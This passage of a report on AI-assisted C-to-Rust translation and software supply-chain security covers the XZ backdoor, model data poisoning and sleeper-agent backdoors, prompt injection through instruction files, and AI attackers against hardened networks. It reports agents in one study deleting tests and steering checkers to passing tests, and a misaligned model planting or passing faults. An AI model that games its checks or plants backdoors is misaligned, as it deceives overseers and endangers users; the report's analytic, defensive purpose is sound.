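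The security results were much better. The researchers put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs and translated the flawed version into Rust. Fifteen could corrupt memory or make the program read or write in the wrong place. In the Rust version, 11 of these were gone, and the other four led at worst to a crash or a controlled stop. Two logic errors also disappeared because the agents had redesigned the code around them, but this was luck because Rust doesn't guarantee it. The remaining three flaws let an attacker crash the interpreter by making it call itself too many times, and two of these were the only flaws to survive in their original form.

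The test covers only old flaws that the researchers already knew about. They did not search the translations for new ones, and a program that fails a quarter of its hidden tests has plenty of new behaviour that could include security mistakes. On the other hand, the study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the models of late 2026. Each result also comes from a single run.

### Ports that people now use

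The largest AI-assisted port with published results is of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that is downloaded 22 million times a month. Bun was written in Zig, which, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory by hand. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that one engineer moved 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The models cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year without AI, and that the project would never have done it. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude.

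For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust and at least two others tried to find faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case, they caught a use-after-free bug in code that compiled cleanly. The team merged the port once it had passed the whole existing test suite, about 60,000 tests, on every platform.

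Nineteen known regressions followed, and the team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one, though some of these fixes came from later work rather than the translation. About 4% of the Rust code is unsafe, a similar share to Android's. Since the merge, the team has completed 11 rounds of AI security review and dealt with the findings, but Sumner doesn't say how many there were.

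A smaller port went more smoothly. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes moving part of a web browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, using Claude Code and Codex. Kling decided what to port and in what order, and guided the tools with hundreds of small prompts. More than 65,000 tests showed no regressions.

This part of a browser is unusually easy to check because it turns JavaScript into a list of simple instructions, and the lists from two versions can be compared. Kling required the old and new versions to produce lists that matched byte for byte. The drawback is that the Rust still looks like C++, because it had to imitate how the old code worked.

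Google's security team has used AI to replace giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, with a Rust version, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). The Rust version is as fast as the original, but the translation needed human oversight.

### When are two programs equivalent?

The goal of all these projects was a new program that behaves the same as the old one, but "the same" is hard to define. The last-name program from the start of this report copies a name into a fixed-size space. A translation should clearly match the original for names that fit, but C doesn't define what happens when a name is too long, so in that case there is no correct behaviour to preserve. The Rust version could reject the name, store all of it, or cut it short, and all three are memory-safe. But if another part of the system looks customers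 up by name, cutting names short could show one customer another's records.

TRACTOR's second set of tests avoids the problem of undefined behaviour by checking only behaviour that C defines. That is sensible, but someone still has to choose what the translated program does in the other cases, and attackers will try the inputs that trigger them.

Even for ordinary inputs, evidence that a translation is equivalent to the original varies widely in strength. A translation that compiles may do almost nothing right, as Intel's first version of libgit2 showed. Passing the original test suite is better evidence, but developers wrote those tests to catch mistakes in the old program, and translation introduces different ones.

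One of Bun's regressions, for example, came from a line of Rust that looked almost identical to the Zig line it replaced but behaved differently. The Zig line checked the result of an operation that also added a file to a list. Zig runs that operation in every version of the program. The most similar-looking Rust construct runs only in the versions developers use for testing, and the compiler removes it from the version users get. The file was therefore never added to the list in the users' version, and a feature that worked for developers broke for users. A reviewer comparing the two lines could easily miss the difference.

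In another case, the translation kept an old bug that let the program write one place past the end of a list, and a placeholder number left in the port made the bug much easier to trigger. The bug was far less dangerous in Rust, because the program stopped with an error message, whereas the old version could have overwritten memory on some platforms.

Tests are also weaker evidence when the translator can influence them. Wang and colleagues tried translating pocketpy, the largest interpreter, without simplifying it first. The translating agent wrote Rust that only ran the original C program. The system caught this, but on the next attempt the managing agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. In a different run, an agent deleted 21 tests. Nothing in the study suggests that the agents had any purpose beyond finishing the task, but a human who trusted their reports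 would have accepted a false translation.

Hidden tests avoid this, and so does running the old and new programs side by side. Google used differential fuzzing for giflib, in which a fuzzer gives both versions the same inputs and reports any difference in the results. Kling did something similar by browsing the web with both engines running.

If three million random inputs produce no difference between the C program and its translation, we can be about 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than one in a million inputs of that kind. This is reassuring for a user who opens ordinary pictures, but less so against an attacker, who can search for a single input on which they differ instead of choosing inputs at random.

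A mathematical proof that the C and Rust programs behave alike would cover every input. Galois is building a tool for this purpose called CLEAR, which compares the two programs in a common low-level form with precisely defined rules. Galois describes it as a tool for both testing, by comparing runs of the programs, and formal verification. Testing covers only the runs somebody has made, so CLEAR's value depends heavily on how much formal verification it achieves. Even a proof of equivalence wouldn't make the Rust program secure, because the program would still have every logic flaw in the C version.

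Wallach considers persuading teams to give up working C code the harder half of the TRACTOR programme. Language models keep getting better at translation, but many old projects have few tests to show that the translated code behaves like the original.

AI can help write the missing tests. Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 of the small TRACTOR projects, at a median cost of about $4 per project. On average, the tests exercised 88% of the branches in the code, and they guided translation as well as expert-written tests did. However, a test can run a branch without detecting a wrong result from it, and none of these projects had more than 3,500 lines.

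### What Android's record supports

The best deployment evidence for Rust still comes from Android, where memory flaws have fallen. Google's engineers also undid medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent 25% less time in review. Many of the same people write both languages, so the difference is unlikely to come only from better programmers choosing Rust.

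Android's Rust is mostly new code, and its developers made decisions about ownership as they designed each part. A translator has to infer such decisions from C code whose programmers never wrote them down. Android's record is therefore much stronger evidence for Rust than for machine translation, for which it is only weak evidence. Machine translation typically fails by changing the program's behaviour in a way the compiler can't detect.

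Google's experience suggests that using Rust for new code can improve security with less work than translating everything. The company concentrated on new and actively changing code, and memory flaws quickly became a smaller share of its vulnerabilities. If flaws are most common in recent code, writing new code in Rust improves security more per line than converting code that people have been checking for flaws for 20 years. The AI bug hunts of 2026 weaken this argument because they have found many flaws in old programs.

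### The Great Refactor

The Institute for Progress's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes a new non-profit organisation that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. It would start with libraries that many products depend on and few people maintain. The US government and industry would share the cost, about $100 million over five years.

That comes to $1 a line, compared with Wallach's estimate of $1,000 for rewriting by hand. The lower figure isn't absurd given what other translations have spent on models alone. Intel spent about two cents a line on its first, broken version of libgit2, Reboot cost between 6 and 11 cents a line, and Bun cost about 31 cents. Most of the proposed budget would pay for expert staff to check the results and help projects adopt them.

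The proposal's estimated savings of about $2 billion are based on three assumptions: an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and fixing a flaw costs $3,000. Removing a memory flaw through translation would then save an average of $27,000, so saving $2 billion would require removing about 74,000 flaws, or 740 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is higher, at about 1,000 per million lines, but it includes flaws since found and fixed, and a well-tested library may have far fewer left. If only 74 per million lines remain, the savings fall to $200 million, which is still twice the cost.

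One objection is that rewriting 100 million lines with AI means trusting 100 million lines of AI-written code. Agents often make security mistakes when they write new features, while the old code has had decades of use and repair. OpenBSD's history suggests that code improves slowly this way, and replacing the code loses some of that improvement.

The objection is weaker for translation than for new code, because a translation adds no new features for an attacker to reach and developers can test it against the original. Translation makes a library safer if it removes more flaws than it introduces. In a library with 740 memory flaws per million lines, a translator could add several hundred logic flaws of similar severity and still leave the library safer. In a library where long searching has left only 20 memory flaws, adding 30 logic flaws would make things worse. Nobody has measured how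 many security flaws AI translation introduces per million lines. The nearest figure is Bun's 19 regressions in half a million lines, but these include faults as harmless as a stray letter on the screen.

This favours starting with parsers, the parts of a program that read files and messages from outside. Wallach suggests that hand-written parsers arguably account for 80% of recorded vulnerabilities in C and C++. Parsers also tend to have clear inputs and outputs, so differential fuzzing works well on them. Google has already replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON data with Rust versions.

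The Institute for Progress lists most of these difficulties itself and adds two more. Many maintainers of C libraries don't know Rust well and might inherit code they can't confidently change. A finished translation also protects nobody until other software switches to it. A distributor can often patch a library without changing the programs that use it. But a Rust version that is tidier than the C original may need to be called differently. Every program that uses the library would then have to change, unless somebody maintains a layer of unsafe code between the programs and the library.

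## Faults planted deliberately in code, models and coding tools

Rewriting a program in Rust removes memory errors, but it doesn't protect users from deliberately planted faults, whether they come from a person, a model or a compiler.

Many accidental faults are of no use to an attacker, but someone who plants a fault chooses one that is useful and hard to notice. A reviewer who catches 95% of accidental faults might therefore catch none of the planted ones. Average fault rates, whether for people or for AI, are a poor measure of this risk, because a single planted fault in a library that runs on millions of servers barely changes the average but could matter more than thousands of ordinary bugs.

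Rescorla's argument against looking for flaws also fails for planted faults. It depends on p, the probability that an attacker will rediscover a flaw. The attacker who planted a fault already knows about it, so p is 1, and disclosure lowers the expected harm whenever private exploitation does any damage.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, argued that reading the source code can't be enough to defend against planted faults, because computers run the instructions that a compiler produces from the source code rather than the source code itself.

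Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had altered a C compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, the result accepted a password he knew as well as the user's real one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed the change, so he added a second one that made the compiler reinsert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then restore the compiler's original source. The login program still let him in, although its source and the compiler's were both clean.

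He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would work with any program that handles other programs. A coding agent is such a program, though it mostly produces source code, which people can at least read.

The main reply came from Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which developed an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998. In the simplest case, a suspect compiler, A, supposedly compiled itself from source code you can read. You compile that source with an unrelated compiler, T. The new copy of A differs from the original as a file but should behave the same way, because it comes from the same source. You then use the new copy to compile A's source again. The result matches the original A bit for bit if A adds nothing that isn't in its source. If A has been inserting something, the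 two differ, unless T inserts the same thing.

Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions, and tried it on four compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted. The largest was GCC, a C compiler widely used in industry. In the first GCC test the files did not match, and tracing the cause took a long time. The cause was an innocent error in GCC's build process, which reused a component from an earlier stage when it should have rebuilt it. After Wheeler corrected this, the files were identical.

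The method assumes that T interprets the source as A's real parent does, that compiling the same source twice gives the same output, and that the machine and the comparison tool are trustworthy. T must also contain no fault that affects this particular result, though it may be slow or even malicious in some unrelated way. For GCC, Wheeler chose a compiler from Intel because it had seemed reliable in early tests and supported many of GCC's extensions to C, so it would probably compile GCC's source. He also saw reasons to trust it, since it came from a different organisation and presumably from different code, and an attacker would have had to corrupt both compilers. But he was testing whether the method worked on a large compiler, which didn't depend on Intel's being trustworthy.

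Even a perfect match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, so a reviewer still has to find any fault planted in the source. Nobody can run this check on an AI model, because a model has no readable source to rebuild it from, and two correct answers to the same programming task rarely match line for line.

### How an attacker gained control of XZ Utils

The best-documented planted fault in open-source software is the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library used in most Linux systems. The backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever planted it, would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers without logging in.

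One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the library for years. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless change in October 2021, then sent more. In spring 2022, other accounts began complaining that Collin was too slow and should hand over the project. Most of these accounts were probably fake, since their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was a hobby. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and began publishing releases in March 2023.

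The backdoor went into a release in February 2024, 28 months after that first change. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, studied 1,020 of the project's commits and found malicious code in only eight. An auditor who checked 100 of those commits at random would have had about a 56% chance of picking at least one of the eight, and would still have had to recognise it as malicious. The attacker's largest contributions were to documentation and translations, which build a reputation without attracting much scrutiny.

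The Microsoft developer Andres Freund found the backdoor about five weeks after the release, when nobody had spotted it by reading the code. He investigated because logins were using a lot of processor time and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors, as he describes in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), a message to a security mailing list. By the time he found it, the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux systems, but not their main releases. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone exploited it.

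### What XZ suggests about relying on AI help

A long record of useful work is weaker evidence of good faith if it takes almost no effort to produce. The XZ attacker needed more than two years to earn trust in one project. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could write believable contributions with much less effort, and an attacker could presumably use them to seek trust in many projects at once. They propose crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody builds a personal reputation on that work.

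That would help only partly. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on a government meeting about software supply chains, says participants considered it important to know who had developed their software and how far to trust those developers. A coding agent's name in a commit shows which product wrote the change, but not who asked for it or why.

AI could also make maintainers less vulnerable to this kind of pressure. Collin gave a stranger more control partly because he had too little time, and an agent that handled routine work might have given him more time. But AI-written reports have overloaded the maintainers of curl, and the XZ attacker took advantage of the same kind of overload.

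Another risk is that an agent will remove a clue without understanding it. The memory errors in XZ appeared more than three weeks before Freund's discovery, and the attacker responded with a supposed fix. In the PatchBench tests, agents often stopped a crash without repairing its cause. A maintainer who asks an agent to get rid of a puzzling error may lose the only visible sign of a worse problem. But an agent with time to investigate every strange slowdown could routinely make discoveries like Freund's, which took luck and persistence.

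### When context makes a model's code less secure

An attacker could try to plant faults in many programs by corrupting a model that writes code. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model could learn hidden behaviour that standard safety training failed to remove, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025).

The security of a model's code can also vary without anybody intending it. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. It repeated each task five times with each of 121 descriptions of who the code was for, all irrelevant to the programming. The share of vulnerable answers was 19% with no description and 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

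CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the starting rate. The absolute increase is eight percentage points, since 68 of 250 answers were vulnerable and about 48 would have been normal. This was also the highest of 120 comparisons, so chance probably exaggerated it somewhat. The general pattern is more convincing than this one result, because mentions of the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement also made the code significantly less secure. Another language model graded the answers. In a sample of 85, it agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

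CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules also taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected its programming. If so, the insecure code was an accident. CrowdStrike's tests are still relevant to planted faults because they show that a model can do well on ordinary security tests but write less secure code for particular users, and that tests which leave out those users won't reveal the problem.

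### Poisoned training data

Poisoning a model means adding training examples that teach it something its developers don't want. Researchers can detect some poisoning. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that was tested on 117 coding models and identified the poisoned ones with more than 97% accuracy. The scanner needs only the model's answers, not its training data or inner workings.

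However, users have to tell the scanner which kinds of flaw to look for, and the tests covered three well-known kinds. The researchers say the method isn't meant to find unusual flaws, so the 97% figure doesn't cover attacks that use them. The code-completion models in the study, including some from the CodeLlama family, are also much simpler than the agents of late 2026. Yan and colleagues add that, in earlier work, some flaws from poisoned models got past human inspection, AI detectors and common code scanners. Those scanners included CodeQL and Semgrep, which field studies have used to check AI-written code.

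Screening the training data is the other obvious defence, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in it in *Homeopathic Learning*. In several of their experiments, adding harmless data made the poisoned data more effective instead of diluting it. A small model never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, it gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned a certain name, and to none of the others.

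A similar effect appeared with harmful behaviour. After training on poisoned examples alone, a model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time under a particular instruction, roughly the same as before training. Training on a mixture that was only one fifth poisoned raised the rate to about 16% under that instruction but left it unchanged under an ordinary one. A developer who tested the suspicious examples separately could have concluded that they were harmless.

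These experiments involved small models, and none of them tested whether the models wrote insecure code. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data did not produce it. But the experiments do show that the result of a safety check on one batch of data may not hold once the batch is added to a larger collection. Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV.

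### Has a model planted a flaw for its own ends?

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a deployed model hiding a flaw in software for its own purposes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an incident that might come close, in which an agent faked identities to plant malware. The description doesn't establish whether the agent was in ordinary use, or whether it was doing more than a task someone had set. The article also says that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

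AI companies take the possibility seriously. An earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, listed eight ways a model could cause catastrophic sabotage. According to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing*, these included sabotaging critical code, poisoning training data and leaving backdoors for future misaligned models. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 heavily for its own programming and did not believe it had dangerous goals.

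METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It considered several of the supporting arguments weak, and said its confidence depended partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Those weeks are good evidence against careless sabotage but much weaker evidence against patient sabotage, because a fault planted for later use causes no incident until someone uses it. Jia Tan's first two years at XZ also passed without an incident.

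### Attacks on coding tools and their dependencies

Attackers can tamper with the software around a model instead of the model itself. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace for add-ons to its code editor offered a tampered version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that it affected people who installed or updated the extension there on Windows or macOS, and that Anthropic's own channels were safe. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the extension collected information about the computer and tried to open a remote connection for the attacker.

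In the same month, someone tried to hijack OpenAI's Codex through an instruction file. According to the security company Forever Security, the file was found in a downloads folder and was meant to make Codex install a malicious package. An ordinary editor only displays such a file, but an agent might follow its instructions. Every document, web page or bug report that an agent reads is therefore part of its attack surface.

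Dependencies, the outside packages that a program needs, are a larger target. JavaScript programmers get most of theirs from npm, a public registry. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) cites research by the security company Qualys on a wave of attacks that hit 639 versions of 323 packages. One package had more than a million downloads a week. The malicious versions stole passwords and access keys during installation, so deleting the package afterwards did not undo the damage.

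Some stolen keys let the thief publish software in the victim's name, which can lead to more planted faults. Shai-Hulud, a worm that first spread through npm in 2025, does this automatically. It reappeared in October 2026 in a package called tensorlake (The Hacker News, *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm*, 2026). Other npm packages that month came from a fake start-up programme and redirected AI agents' requests to the attackers' services (The Hacker News, *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware*, 2026).

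Bad packages were a problem before AI, and people still install them, but an agent may add a dependency without anybody looking at it. A model can also invent the name of a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker who registers that name can choose what the next user installs. Weaknesses in the registry add to the risk. Adebayo (2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*) describes a flaw in npm's publishing system that exposed packages with 10 million downloads, though this doesn't mean that anyone tampered with them. Attackers use AI as well. Amazon has linked a series of package attacks to North Korean hackers and says that generative AI is changing what malicious packages look like (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*).

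These attacks also complicate the advice to install patches quickly. A user who waited a day before updating the Claude Code extension would have avoided the bad version. Most Linux users escaped the XZ backdoor because their systems adopt new releases slowly. But delay also leaves known flaws open for longer. Users could install security fixes at once and let other updates wait, but this works only if the channel that delivers the fixes is secure.

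### When the same models write, review and repair

Project teams could soon use one copy of a model to write a change, a second to review it and a third to repair the flaws the second finds. Suppose the first copy leaves 100 flaws and the reviewer catches 70% of them, leaving 30. Another reviewer that also catches 70%, and whose misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would reduce the 30 to nine. But if each added reviewer is a copy that misses exactly the same flaws, 30 remain however many the team adds. Copies could do even worse on planted faults, because a copy of the model that planted a fault may be misaligned in the same way and deliberately let it through.

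Real reviewers are somewhere in between. Copies of one model can catch each other's mistakes, as when one copy of Claude found a memory bug that another had written while porting Bun to Rust. In Sun and colleagues' study, agents recognised about 70% of the flaws in their own code when asked. But that figure covers only self-review, so we can't tell from it whether a different model would have caught more.

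CrowdStrike found more direct evidence that models can share a weakness. It also tested a smaller model that another developer built and DeepSeek then trained on R1's answers. This model had much the same biases as R1, often in a more extreme form. A reviewer with a different name and size may therefore not be independent if it learned from the same source.

The FLAWED study provides another hint that models from different companies share blind spots. Its graders, models from OpenAI and Anthropic, usually missed one particular bug in the Linux patches. Shared training may be the reason, but the maintainers' own first fix had the same bug, so it may simply have been hard for anyone to see.

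However, AISLE's system found flaws in curl after two leading tools had found nothing more, so differently designed systems don't all miss the same flaws. A direct test is still missing, in which several models review the same flawed code and researchers measure how much more often a model misses its own family's flaws than other models do. It would be easier to run than the studies of patching, because the researchers would already know where the flaws were.

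Shared weaknesses matter even if the total number of flaws stays the same. An attacker who wants to break into 1,000 programs has to search 1,000 times if each has a different flaw, but may need to search only once if one model made the same mistake in all of them. Defenders can also look for a known pattern everywhere at once, but they then have to get 1,000 owners to install the repair.

Wheeler's standard for a second compiler is also useful for a second reviewer. He preferred a compiler from a different organisation with different code, and considered an older version of the same compiler much less convincing. AI models from different companies meet the first condition but meet the second less well, because they learn from much of the same public code.

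## Arguments and tests concerning a later, more capable attacker

Most of the evidence so far describes attackers and defenders with roughly equal tools. A later misaligned system could be far more capable than today's defenders.

A later, more capable attacker might find flaws that today's tools miss, such as most of the 80 hard ones in the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws.

A more capable attacker would also need only one way in. If an organisation has 100 separate routes into its network, each with a 1% chance of being usable, the chance that at least one works is 63%. If defenders halve the chance for every route, the overall chance falls only to 39%.

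The attacker may also be an AI system that already has access, because agents now write so much new code. A misaligned coding agent might have been given the passwords and permissions that an outsider would have to steal, and removing flaws from the code wouldn't stop the agent from using them.

### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks defenders could hold out even against a superintelligent attacker. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) responds to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In the scenario's worse ending, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario has the leading AI gain enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve.

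Buterin expects the "endgame" in software to strongly favour defence. An attacker who alone has a superhuman bug finder will find many flaws, but if everyone has one, developers can run it on each change and remove the flaws before release. This would also avoid delays in installing patches, but only for new code, since old flaws are already on people's machines.

Buterin supports this view partly with a chart in which flaws per thousand lines of code fall over time. The chart is weak evidence because it comes from an AI-generated survey and assumes top-quality security practice, which most software doesn't get. His better argument concerns the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies, which think at 2,400 times human speed. If they couldn't write code free of serious flaws, superintelligence would be less powerful than the scenario assumes.

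That works as a criticism of the scenario, but it helps real defenders only if some of the capable systems are on their side. Buterin accepts this and says defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

Buterin also expects two kinds of flaw to persist. Some arise because human intentions are complicated and hard to write down. Others will remain in software that isn't critical to security, because its makers will use cheaper programming to add features instead of making the code safer. He thinks neither kind affects whether an attacker can take full control of the systems that keep people alive.

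Schneier describes a similar future for software already in use, a "self-healing network" in which AI agents continually scan an organisation's programs and patch the vulnerabilities they find. Software licences would have to change first, because vendors decide when patches come out.

### Saxe's objections

In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, the security researcher Saxe (2026) accepts that cheap superintelligence could help remove memory errors with little human involvement. Other flaws depend on rules that may not be written anywhere in the program. In one of his examples, a hospital database should show patient records only to doctors who are US citizens, but it also shows them to nurse practitioners who are citizens. No AI system, however capable, could detect this error from the code alone. Somebody has to supply the rule, and sometimes people have to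 decide what it should be.

Saxe also argues that defenders can't know when they have found every vulnerability. He borrows a comparison with fishing in a murky lake, where catching nothing may mean that the lake is empty or that you need a net instead of a rod. A better tool may still find more, as AISLE's system did in curl.

A mathematical proof covers more cases than any search could check, but it depends on assumptions about the world. Suppose a proof shows that a program can't leak secrets as long as its input is safe, and the program takes its input from a website its owners trust. If somebody breaks into the website, the proof is still valid, but the program may leak secrets. Modern programs also depend on services run by other organisations that don't share their code, so a proof about the whole system has to leave that code out.

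Saxe's last point is that many break-ins need no software flaw. A self-copying AI could persuade people to hand over their passwords and card details, then use these to obtain more computing power. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. This is better evidence about AI attackers than statistics on human criminals. However, an attacker that finds an exposed password has no reason to try anything harder, so the same models might have used software flaws if there had been no exposed passwords.

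Buterin and Saxe both expect AI to remove many ordinary coding errors but leave flaws in what people intended. They disagree about whether critical systems have flaws of intent, and Saxe, who thinks they do, seems to be right. A power company has to decide which employees may operate equipment from home and who can override the rules in an emergency, and those decisions can go wrong in the same way as the hospital's. Buterin's view is a better fit for small components with simple rules, such as a program that must refuse any update its vendor hasn't signed.

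Saxe nevertheless wants defenders to fix as many flaws as possible. An attacker has many options, so each of them should be difficult, and it now looks feasible to make it quite expensive for attackers to find and exploit a flaw before defenders do, particularly in code that many products share. He recommends spending each dollar where it prevents the most expected harm and moving the money as flaws run out or AI improves. One of his suggestions is binary rewriting, which adds memory checks to a compiled program. It is imperfect but could help with old software whose source code has been lost.

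### A hardened network against two generations of models

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested increasingly capable attackers against an unchanged network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the Institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The takeover requires 32 steps, which the Institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

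The Institute then built harder networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest network, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network took five months to build and secure, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design. The table gives the times and costs from that article.

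| Model | Compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The Institute said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. By OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.

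The test was easier than a real attack. The models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't describe what the public versions will do. Nobody was defending the network, and a security team might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the Institute had intended, which makes the result weaker evidence about an attacker starting from outside. The test covered only one network, and even there, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

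Still, a company that had tested this network with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen every attack fail, yet the next generation of models got in every time. The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out much longer. Passing a test against today's best attacker is therefore poor evidence that a network will withstand the next one.

The result doesn't refute Buterin, because nobody had used GPT-6 Astra to harden the network first. A more direct test would have a model find and fix the network's vulnerabilities, then have the same model and its successor attack it. If the repaired network kept out the original model but not its successor, such hardening would last about one model generation.

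The AI security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

Nobody knows how long those targets will hold. In February 2026, the Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would grow about sixfold in a year and double nearly 13 times over the five years a program might stay in use. No trend is reliable that far ahead, but this one could cause trouble much sooner for software that people harden once and then leave alone.

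### Weaknesses that no code repair can fix

Encryption software can be free of coding errors and still give no protection if the mathematics behind it is weak. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered that some cryptographic methods used to secure the internet are weaker than people had believed. These weaknesses are mathematical, so they have been there since the methods were designed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms.

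The statement says the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, US agencies had differed on the threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes a National Security Agency notice that called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Three other federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

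Translating an encryption library into Rust, or proving that it follows the standard exactly, would reproduce a weakness in the standard. The library's users and everyone they exchange data with have to replace the algorithm. The companies recommend moving to NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics that doesn't have these weaknesses. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned. Devices that no longer receive updates can't make the change.

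Patching also relies on cryptography. A computer normally checks an update's digital signature before installing it, so an attacker who could forge signatures could pass off malicious software as an update. The companies haven't said whether the weaknesses affect any signature methods.

The discovery also weakens Mozilla's case for optimism, which rested partly on AI having found nothing that elite human researchers couldn't have found. Experts scrutinize widely used cryptography more than almost any other software, yet nobody seems to have published these weaknesses before. But the people who found them wanted them fixed, and owners now have a chance to switch algorithms before anyone attacks, which is the order of events Buterin hopes for.

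Owners may have to switch algorithms more than once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that earlier in 2026, researchers using Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature method. That finding affected no system in use, and the later findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. But the HAWK result is a reason to build software in which owners can replace an algorithm without rewriting everything around it.

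### Who gets the stronger model first

Buterin's argument depends most on defenders having models about as good as the attacker's. AI companies try to arrange this by giving defenders early access. Anthropic did so through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI planned to limit GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

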